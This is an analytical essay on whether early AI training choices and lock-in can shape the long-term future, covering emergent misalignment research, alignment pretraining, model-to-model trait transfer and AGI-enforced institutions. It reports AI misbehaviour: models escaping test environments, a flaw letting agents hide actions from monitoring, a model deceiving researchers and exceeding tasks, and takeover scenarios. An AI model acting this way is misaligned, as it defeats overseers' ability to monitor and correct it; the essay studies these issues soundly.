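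They found a likely candidate inside GPT-4o, a pattern of activity they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In pretraining text, the pattern responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the sources of similar patterns in four other models and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Pretraining seems to teach a model many characters, and fine-tuning on bad examples seems to make it more likely to act like one of the villains.

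*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a finding that models trained on different narrow datasets of bad examples change in nearly the same internal direction. So emergent misalignment looks fairly convergent once it starts, but whether it starts depends on what developers train on. In Wang and colleagues' tests, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

Developers can in principle check the examples they train a model on. They have less control over reinforcement learning, where the model may discover that some forms of cheating earn high scores. *Knowingly Wrong* also cites a case in which such cheating caused emergent misalignment during a company's regular training.

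### What models read about AI

If models learn the characters they play from pretraining, what people write about AI might affect how AI systems behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved either well or badly.

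The team then asked each model to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one in thousands of scenarios. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Documents about AI behaving badly raised the rate to 51%, while documents about AI behaving well lowered it to 9%. The documents about good behavior also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% in scenarios they had not covered.

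All the models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The early choice of training data therefore made a large difference that post-training did not remove.

But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make such conduct easier to correct in later training. If so, an early choice can have a lasting effect that is the opposite of what people would expect, which makes it harder to use such choices to shape later systems.

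Including the good examples at some point before post-training also mattered more than including them from the start. Adding them only in the last 1% of training before post-training led to a final misalignment rate of about 15%, compared with 13% for adding them throughout, and took about a tenth as many artificial documents.

The experiment has important limits. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on high-end chips, so the team could do only one run per condition and could not measure differences due to chance. The models were also far weaker than leading ones, and choosing the right answer to a two-option question is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

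### How much survives later training

Developers can quickly improve or worsen a model's conduct after pretraining. Wang and colleagues trained a model on about 120 examples of secure code and almost completely reversed the misalignment caused by earlier training on insecure code. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites evidence that ten harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's safety training.

This is probably because fine-tuning makes shallower changes than pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models quickly return to the patterns they learned in pretraining when researchers train them in the opposite direction. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites studies in which behaviour learned in pretraining was harder to remove later than behaviour learned in fine-tuning.

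Training that apparently reverses misalignment may leave some of it behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model passed the standard tests almost perfectly. When they asked for answers formatted as code, it gave misaligned ones 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without that request. Mixing the good and bad examples hid the problem more than it removed it. A model trained on a mix containing 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22% of the time when it had to use the code format.

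Some training methods may make good behavior last longer. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compared the effect of harmful fine-tuning on two models. The score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08 in a model that developers had rewarded for beneficial traits, and by 0.36 in one without that training. However, the second model had skipped this stage of reinforcement learning entirely, so a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might have had the same effect.

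Early training seems to help some traits last, but others need regular reinforcement. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), models that had learned values from the start of pretraining still scored best on tests of values after further training on chemistry text. But they and the other models lost much of their resistance to prompts designed to get around safety rules. Such prompts worked about 2% of the time before the extra training and 20% to 60% of the time after it. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry examples kept the rate at about 2%.

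### From one model to the next

Each of these experiments follows a single model, but companies replace their models every few months. An early choice can matter for long only if its effects pass from one model to the next.

One documented case of an early training choice shaping later systems involves a verbal habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The company eventually traced this to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal for that personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of the total but contained two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin", or almost 80 times as many per response as other answers.

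The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI also reused some of its models' answers as training examples, and found many mentions of goblins in those used for GPT-5.5. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add a written instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

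The habit of mentioning goblins shows that an unintended trait can outlast several models and even the feature that produced it. It's unclear how much of the habit passed through reused answers, because the faulty reward may also have affected GPT-5.5 directly. Goblins are easy to find with a word search, but a tendency to mislead people in rare situations would be much harder to filter out.

Generated data might even pass on traits without any explicit reference to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers, sometimes expressed a preference for cats too. But as the paper's title suggests, the effect may depend on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters. If so, the experiments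 are weaker evidence about what happens when companies train a new model from scratch.

An AI grader could pass on one of its traits to another model by giving higher scores to answers that show it. Wang and colleagues showed that a grader can make another model broadly misaligned, but they had told the grader to reward wrong answers. The evidence would be stronger if the grader had passed on its own preferences without being told to.

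Written specifications can outlast any particular model. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI system gives feedback on a model's answers according to principles written by people. Developers can apply the same document to each new model, so this is probably the easiest way to pass on a trait deliberately. If an older model gives the feedback, though, it may also pass on its interpretation of the principles. The experiments on pretraining text suggest that written descriptions of good conduct can shape a model, but those experiments don't track a specification through several generations of models.

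AI systems may also help to design their successors. In one of Tice and colleagues' scenarios, a model can give its successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The small models they tested could not design a successor, so the answers only indicate what those models predict an AI assistant would do. In the goblin case, OpenAI used Codex to compare answers and find the faulty reward, which made the trait easier to remove. Anthropic's models already take part in most of its research tasks, so the influence of models on their successors' traits may grow, for good or ill.

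If developers trained a new model from random parameters, early training choices could no longer affect it through the old model's parameters. Those choices could still affect it if developers kept the same data, graders and specifications, much as the QWERTY layout outlasted the typewriters it was designed for. They could also affect it through new web text, which includes text by and about earlier AI systems.

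### Replacement every few months

Suppose a company releases a new model every three months, or twenty in five years, and each one keeps a fixed fraction of a trait from the one before. After five years, about a millionth of the original trait remains if the fraction is 50%, about 12% if it is 90%, and about 82% if it is 99%. A trait can also grow from one model to the next, as the goblin trait did until OpenAI intervened.

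Because developers replace AI systems often, most traits disappear unless something renews them, such as a dataset that developers reuse or customers who keep rewarding the same kind of answer. Early technical choices are most likely to last if they become standard practice. Developers can still change a standard practice when they have a reason to, but they won't do so because of a harmful trait that nobody has noticed.

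If chance differences in training matter a great deal, repeating a good training method may not produce the same result. McCoy's models shared the same training data and method, but some still learned the wrong rule. A developer who wanted to preserve moral concern would have to test each new model for it, particularly in unfamiliar situations.

All of this assumes that people can keep replacing their models. If one system gained a decisive advantage, or if people lost the ability to retrain it, its dispositions at that point could last much longer than those of any earlier model. Early choices would then matter to the extent that they had shaped that system, even if their effects had been fading with each new model.

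## Whether the effects of early choices can last

The effects of most human decisions, like most traits of AI models, have faded or have mixed with so many other causes that nobody can trace them. A sceptic could therefore expect that what people do about AI now will make no predictable difference in the distant future. Philosophers usually raise this "wash-out" objection against longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the very long run.

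The objection is more plausible as a claim about what people can know than about what they can change. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, imagines someone who knows the true odds of every consequence of every action. Such a person could write a book of instructions for world leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow it. Real people know far less. Experts' political and economic forecasts are sometimes little better than chance, and they get worse the further ahead they look. Complex systems are hard to predict because small disturbances can have large effects. Tarsney also finds it hard to think of anyone who foresaw the effects their actions would have even a few centuries later.

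A choice makes a lasting difference only if its outcome lasts and the outcome that would have occurred without it would also have lasted. For example, if a country bans a practice that it would otherwise have banned ten years later, the earlier ban makes only ten years' difference, even if it lasts forever.

### Events that cancel an effect

Tarsney turns the objection into a calculation. Suppose that an action raises by p the chance that the world will be in some better state a thousand years from now, and that this state is worth v more per year than the alternative. Events that cancel the effect then occur at a constant rate of r per year. Some of them destroy the better state, and others would have brought it about anyway. After the first such event, it no longer matters what anyone did at the start. If humanity stays on Earth until time T, when the planet becomes uninhabitable, the long-run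 value of the action is

p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt

Unless r is tiny, the integral is close to 1/r, which is the average time until an event cancels the effect. If r is 1% a year, the effect lasts 100 years on average, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 1 in 22,000.

Tarsney's example is a gift of $1 million towards preventing human extinction. He assumes it raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion, a figure he considers almost certainly far too low. If human life on Earth is worth 6 billion years of healthy life annually, the gift is worth 0.00012 healthy years for each year the effect lasts. The same money would buy about 10,000 healthy years if spent on public health in poor countries. To match that, the effect would have to last 83 million years on average.

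Less pessimistic assumptions change the result greatly. If people settle other stars, the amount at stake grows roughly with the cube of time, and the gift is the better choice as long as cancelling events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. Even if they don't, the effect would have to last only about 170 years, assuming the gift reduced the risk by one in ten billion and the future solar system supported a hundred times as much value as Earth does now.

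Nobody knows r, the annual rate of cancelling events, and uncertainty about it tends to favour the long-term view. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the rate is 1% a year and a 1% chance that it is one in a million a year. The effect then lasts about 10,000 years on average, with nearly all of that average coming from the unlikely case, but it will probably last about a century. Tarsney concludes that longtermism looks robust for people who are willing to stake a great deal on small chances of huge benefits. People who are unwilling to do so may need to show that r is low.

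### Extinction and takeover

Many people who accept the wash-out objection make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at about 50%. On those figures, the chance that our region would stay empty is only about 25%. Someone with no idea whether the replacements would be better or worse than us should therefore lower their estimate of the long-run value of preventing extinction by about 75%.

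AI takeover is a harder case for the sceptic. An AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation, so preventing a takeover would mainly change who runs civilisation, not whether one exists. A takeover is therefore bad in the long run only if an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. Most people think it would be, which commits them to the view that an event this century can predictably affect how good the distant future is. MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept this judgement while refusing to make any about which country becomes dominant.

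A sceptic might answer that all human futures are more like one another than like an AI future. MacAskill replies that human futures could still differ dramatically in value. The sceptic could also stay consistent by dropping the long-term case against takeover. Preventing a takeover would still be urgent because it might kill people, and that reason requires no forecast about the distant future. So MacAskill still has to explain how any effect could last.

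### AI-enforced institutions

The most detailed explanation comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. In MacAskill's summary of their argument, a group that already dominates the world could preserve a constitution as follows:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
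2. It gives the AGI the power to enforce the constitution, for instance by making all police and military machines obey it. The AGI also stops anyone from building machines that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local accident can destroy them all.
4. It regularly restarts the original version to check whether the versions in use have kept their goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what they meant by the US Constitution.

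An institution can store an AGI's goals reliably by keeping several copies. If each copy of a piece of data has a one in a thousand chance of an error, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and among seven copies about 35 times in a trillion. It is harder to make sure that the AGI keeps its goals while it learns. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest restarting several unchanged copies of the AGI for each important decision, presenting the facts to them in different orders and letting them vote. If an argument kept changing the AGIs' values, the institution could prevent them from considering it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy or even all technological progress.

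The institution would also have to suppress opponents. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, so assigning an AI to watch one person constantly would have cost about $88,000 a year. There were only enough chips to watch a few million people. Finnveden and his co-authors expect the cost to fall and the supply of chips to grow, and doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone so closely.

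The plan depends on people being able to give an AGI the goals they intend. Finnveden and his co-authors think this would be easier for a dominant institution than for today's developers, because it could ban rival AI systems and take as long as it liked to inspect its own. But inspection would have to be much better than it is now. Dubiński and colleagues found that models that pass today's standard tests can still misbehave in other situations. An institution that trusted such tests might preserve an undetected fault in its AGI as well as its constitution.

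The plan also requires overwhelming power, at least at first. Rival countries could instead build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them, but each would have to verify that the other's military machines would obey the treaty. MacAskill thinks this could become possible with advances in interpreting an AI's parameters. Alien civilisations might disrupt even a dominant institution. Leaving them aside, Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, though they treat only a probability of "at least 20%" as fairly well supported.

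Those claims are about what is feasible, but perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution that its founders could never change. If all minds that reflect enough come to agree, an institution could keep different values only by refusing to reflect, and the authors hope few would choose this.

### Rulers, successors and fixed beliefs

Death has limited how long any ruler's values could last. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s and staffing the government, army and police with copies of himself. Medicine might also eliminate ageing, which would let rulers stay in power indefinitely without uploading their minds.

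The historical evidence is mixed on how much the deaths of rulers matter. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years if nobody aged, evidently because most lose power for other reasons first. But Finnveden and his co-authors also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be right, because a ruler's death matters most in a regime that is already secure against coups and invasions. A longer life would then do little to keep a weak ruler in power, but it could let a secure ruler stay permanently and keep the regime's ideology the same unless he changed his mind.

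Rulers who did die could design their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems, with makers who choose what the systems want. A dictator could then govern a population that sincerely supported him, without needing to spy on it. Even without a dictator, each generation could give the next its own moral views. Choosing successors' values in this way would require far more precise control than developers have today. OpenAI, for instance, did not intend GPT-5.5 to keep mentioning goblins. Rival groups could also design successors with opposing values, and their conflict would continue.

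People might also learn to change their own beliefs and desires. A believer could make himself permanently certain of his religion, or make himself want to obey a teacher and want to keep that desire. MacAskill thinks social pressure could lead ordinary people to fix in themselves the views their community considers essential. But someone who can no longer notice a mistake will keep acting on it, and rivals who can still learn may overtake him. Fixed beliefs about facts are therefore most likely to last in people who have no serious rivals. Fixed values are less of a handicap, because a person can learn to pursue them better without questioning them.

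### Fewer disruptions

Even a ruler with perfect control over his followers could lose power to outsiders or because of a new invention. Inventions have changed people's beliefs before. Printing helped spread Protestantism, and farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. MacAskill expects such upheavals to stop at technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has discovered essentially everything it can, but nobody knows how far away that is. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that a dominant group wouldn't have to wait until then, since no invention is likely to let a powerless faction defeat a group with unlimited numbers of loyal AI systems. They are less sure about computer security, since a single successful attack could do worldwide damage if one system ran everything.

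Foreign pressure can undo a country's choices, but it would end if one power ruled the world. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it. Japan almost completely gave up guns for a time, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world dictator would also never have to listen to an opposing argument. MacAskill also thinks that the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. A dictator could still choose to give up power, but that would depend on his character, since nothing would force him to.

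The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any single power could rule the world permanently. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argued that the only scenario in MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that might produce such a ruler was a sudden AI takeoff, which he considers unlikely. He added that even a power that ruled Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. That limit makes little practical difference, because a billion years is long enough for almost any purpose. His doubt about a sudden takeoff is a more serious objection, though the METR findings on acceleration at Anthropic make a rapid takeoff somewhat easier to believe than it was when he wrote.

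Early choices may have lasting effects even without a single ruler. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles one could keep it indefinitely. The first division of space would then matter a great deal, whether settlers claimed stars on arrival, bought them at auction or received them under an agreed plan. MacAskill estimates that the sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies as well. Settlement could therefore begin soon after AI transformed industry.

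Defenders have had the advantage before, as with castles and trenches, but attackers eventually overcame it each time. For the first division of space to last, defenders would have to keep the advantage at every later level of technology. Even then, the advantage would preserve only the owners' control, and they might trade their stars away or change their minds about what to do with them.

A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, asked what would happen if several immortal rulers or AI institutions had conflicting values. They might fight until one wiped out the others, or create new beings unlike themselves. Either way, natural selection would resume. Secure borders are the best answer, since selection slows when nobody can take anything from anybody else, but they would not stop selection during the race to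 claim the stars. If Buhler is right that this race rewards the most expansive values, those who end up owning the stars may have been through a lot of selection before their borders became secure.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A government that wants to last forever doesn't need to know how at the start. MacAskill imagines world leaders who can secure their power for ten years and use that time to find a way to secure it for another twenty, then forty. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Values can also become fixed gradually. Leaders might first secure only their hold on office and decide later which laws to make permanent.

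Whether a government can last indefinitely depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first term. If it stays at 10%, the government has a 12% chance of surviving twenty terms and a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. If the risk halves each term, the chance of surviving forever is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

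Even a risk that keeps falling may not fall fast enough for the government to survive forever. If the risk in each term is 10% divided by the term's number, it is 10% in the first term, 5% in the second and about 3.3% in the third. The government then has about a 47% chance of surviving a thousand terms, but its chance of surviving forever is again zero. Permanent survival is possible only if the risks of all future terms add up to a finite total.

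Any risk that the government cannot reduce, such as Tarsney's constant r, would eventually end a lock-in. If the first term lasts 10 years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, the first ten terms last 10,230 years in total. A remaining risk of one in ten thousand a year would by itself cut the chance of surviving that long to about 36%. But a regime that lasted ten thousand years could still do a great deal of harm, or decide who settled the stars.

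MacAskill thinks a group could already have reached escape velocity. He suggests that if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI-enforced institutions then preserve liberal ideas, the framers of the US Constitution will have shaped the far future in roughly the way they wanted. That may be true, but they could not have foreseen that race. France's constitution of 1791 lasted only about a year, so looking only at the US Constitution makes it seem easier than it was to know which choices would last.

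Finnveden and his co-authors add a more general reason to expect stability. If civilisation has a fixed chance each year of entering a state that never changes, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. A chance of 0.1% a year comes to 63% over a thousand years and more than 99.99% over ten thousand. But this doesn't establish whether the permanent state will depend on anything people do now. Present choices may mostly matter, if at all, by influencing a later event that determines the permanent state. For instance, a rule about the treatment of AI systems might last only thirty years but still affect a permanent constitution's provisions about them.

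### How much this century could settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. The estimate is consistent with a century that shifts the odds without settling the outcome, and with one that might settle it completely. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, so that the variance is 2,500. It falls by a third if events this century move the chance of the good outcome from 50% to either 79% or 21%. It also falls by a third on average if this century has a one-third chance of settling the outcome completely and a two-thirds chance of making no difference.

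He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction and AI takeover. The figure is a judgement, not the result of a model. He bases it partly on how soon AI might transform the world, and in Forethought's summary he put the chance of an intelligence explosion beginning within ten years at more than one in three. *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2022) replies to a very different argument of MacAskill's, that our era is very unlikely to be especially influential. A century that settled a third of the uncertainty about the whole future would be influential by any ordinary standard, but Mogensen found MacAskill's definition of an influential time ambiguous, so MacAskill's two positions may not strictly contradict each other.

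Other supporters have been less sure about lock-in. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest points in his case that this century could be the most important in history, and his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it mostly addresses whether lock-in is possible, while MacAskill's estimate also depends on whether anyone will want lock-in and achieve it.

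Since the 2025 essay, critics have mostly questioned whether the effects would be predictable. One objection is that extinction is inherently stable, whereas improvements to values and institutions will probably fade unless a lock-in soon follows. If so, the case for working on values depends heavily on how likely lock-in is. Another objection is that MacAskill gives good reasons to think effects could last but much weaker ones to think we can tell which would be good. For example, immortal rulers might become tyrants, or they might become wiser by living with the consequences of their mistakes. A space treaty signed now might prevent a land grab, or it might rule out a better treaty that AI advisers could have helped write.

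The second criticism seems largely right about detailed proposals but is less convincing about extreme cases. People don't need precise foresight to expect worse results from a sadist with permanent control of the world than from several governments that can still correct one another. The effects of early choices are probably most predictable when the options differ most in how much people could still change afterward.

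### What lock-in would preserve

Any mechanism that could protect good values would protect bad ones equally well. If European governments had made their laws permanent in 1700, they would have preserved slavery and judicial torture. According to Democracy Journal's *The Long Long Long Run*, MacAskill worries that there is little reason to think our values are the best ones. Future people may well find some of our practices as shocking as we find slavery.

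Lock-in could also remove the ways people discover such mistakes. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually progresses because scientists with old views die, not because they change their minds. MacAskill thinks the same may be true of morality. Long lives would then slow moral progress even if nobody intended to, and parents who gave their children their own convictions could stop it entirely. An institution that protected its AI systems from dangerous arguments would be unable to tell a corrupting argument from a correct one.

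In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wrote that if lock-in is coming anyway, people should push for open-minded values, but he thought it "even better" to remove the risk of lock-in (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). Removing the risk may itself require a permanent restriction, because a society that wants to remain free to change has to stop anyone from seizing the power to end that freedom.

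Finnveden and his co-authors therefore suggest an institution that resists change from all but a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This is the most attractive kind of lock-in, but someone would still have to define the approved sources. Letting only humans vote, for example, might permanently exclude AI systems that later turned out to have interests of their own, while letting every AI system vote could give control to whoever made the most copies.

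People may also lock in their values because they fear that someone else will do it first. MacAskill points out that failing to protect your values can look reckless if fascists might take over later, and that a fascist could reason the same way about liberals. Rulers have often acted on such fears. In 1209, Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

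Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that its present values are good enough to keep forever, and that fifty more years of debate would raise the chance to 80%. If a rival might use those years to impose bad values permanently, waiting is better only if the risk of the rival doing so is below 25%. A government that expected to become wiser could therefore decide to make its present values permanent at once. Its preparations would give its rivals more reason to fear waiting.

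## Whether people can steer AI development under competition

An early choice may have lasting effects, but it gives people influence only if someone is free to make it. Technological determinism is the view that technology follows a course people cannot change. In debates about AI, the usual argument for this view is that several companies can build powerful systems, each gains by building them first, and none can stop the others. If one developer holds back, another proceeds, so restraint affects only who builds a system and when.

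In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train and inspect their systems, and on whether they are willing or obliged to hold one back. He denies that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

The determinist argument is strongest on timing. Suppose the leading developer stops for six weeks. If its nearest rival is two weeks behind, the next advance arrives two weeks late and the rival ends up four weeks ahead. If the rival is three months behind, the advance arrives six weeks late and the leader keeps a smaller lead. But the rival's system may still behave differently from the leader's. Similarly, railways would have spread in the nineteenth century whoever built the Liverpool and Manchester line, but a different builder might have chosen a different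 gauge.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which China might race ahead if the United States slowed down. He is still fairly hopeful, because leaders of both countries would probably dislike an economy that doubled every six months, and spying would make a secret acceleration hard to hide. Each side could then respond to what the other did, as in Axelrod's repeated games. But if one side could win a decisive advantage by accelerating briefly, the other might not get a chance to respond.

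### When competition makes the choice

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Farmland feeds more people than the same area of hunting ground, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease, so most people would probably have rejected farming if given a choice.

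People today seem to have some freedom to make choices that competition doesn't favor. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for instance, which Assadi thinks makes those countries less competitive. But he suspects that this freedom may be temporary. People far above subsistence can survive despite inefficient practices, and technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate those practices. If growth and invention eventually stop, there will be enough time for competition to do so.

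He identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Rivals could also coordinate without a government, as countries did when they phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that groups could ignore their competitors, as some Andaman islanders could before farmers had ships able to reach them. If competition always wins when all three conditions are missing, then

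P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. If each is 50%, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. To put this minimum below 1%, someone would have to think each condition about 80% likely even after the others had failed.

The formula gives no minimum for people who think competition might not take over even if these conditions don't hold. It also doesn't imply that an evolutionary future would be bad. Hall might welcome one, since he expects competition to reward honesty. Assadi leaves open whether it would be bad and claims only that ruling it out would be a serious mistake.

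Coordination is the condition that AI companies and governments can most easily work on now, but it requires trust. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid fighting, but the stronger side might then use its share to demand more. Assadi suggests that countries could deposit money that they would lose if they cheated, or jointly build machines to enforce the agreement.

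Such machines would be difficult to trust. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest wrote nuclear warhead inspection software that had to give false results while looking correct to experts who read the code. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. Assadi also points out that the more competition decides events, the less anyone can do to change them. The most obvious remedy, a world government, could become a permanent tyranny.

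### Two earlier attempts at restraint

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. Scientists appear to have complied. The following February, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the laboratories it funded, and it began relaxing them within a few years as the dangers began to seem smaller.

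The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months, and the strictest rules lasted only a few years. They slowed research and made it more expensive, and they soon came under competitive pressure. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work. Bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978, so Asilomar mostly affected the timing of the technology. But it also established a lasting practice of having committees review risky genetic experiments.

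Nuclear non-proliferation mainly involved powerful states restraining other states. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later, only nine have them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament from the five recognised nuclear powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian sites. American security guarantees and threats also did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

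Restraint on the spread of nuclear weapons has lasted far longer than the Asilomar rules, and probably changed the course of events. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006. The nuclear powers recognised by the treaty did little to restrain themselves, and the world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Enforcement also contributed to a war when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, partly over weapons programmes that no longer existed.

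Asilomar worked among a small community of scientists who relied mostly on public money and had so far earned almost nothing from the technology. AI developers, by contrast, have investors and customers waiting. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Like nuclear weapons, the largest AI models require specialised equipment to produce. Making bomb fuel takes large plants, and training the models takes advanced chips, whose production depends on a few countries, including Taiwan and the Netherlands. But anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it like any other file, and better methods reduce the number of chips needed to train the next one. Controls like those on nuclear material could therefore work better for the largest training runs than for models that have already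 spread.

### The pauses of 2026

A pause only delays AI development if developers afterwards build the same systems in the same way. It changes the course of development if it leads to systems that behave differently, safety practices that outlast the scare, or actions that rivals would not otherwise have taken.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company in effect accepted the determinist argument for cases where rivals were close behind.

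OpenAI nevertheless paused frontier training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had halted this training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

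*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI used its eleven-day pause in September to have teams of agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, also found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched this flaw, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. The delay itself matters little, but the pause will have had a more lasting effect if the barriers are still in place when they become inconvenient.

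OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model's documents and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely, but this doesn't show that the model stays within its authority. Outsiders could test that better by giving both models unfamiliar tasks with opportunities to exceed their instructions.

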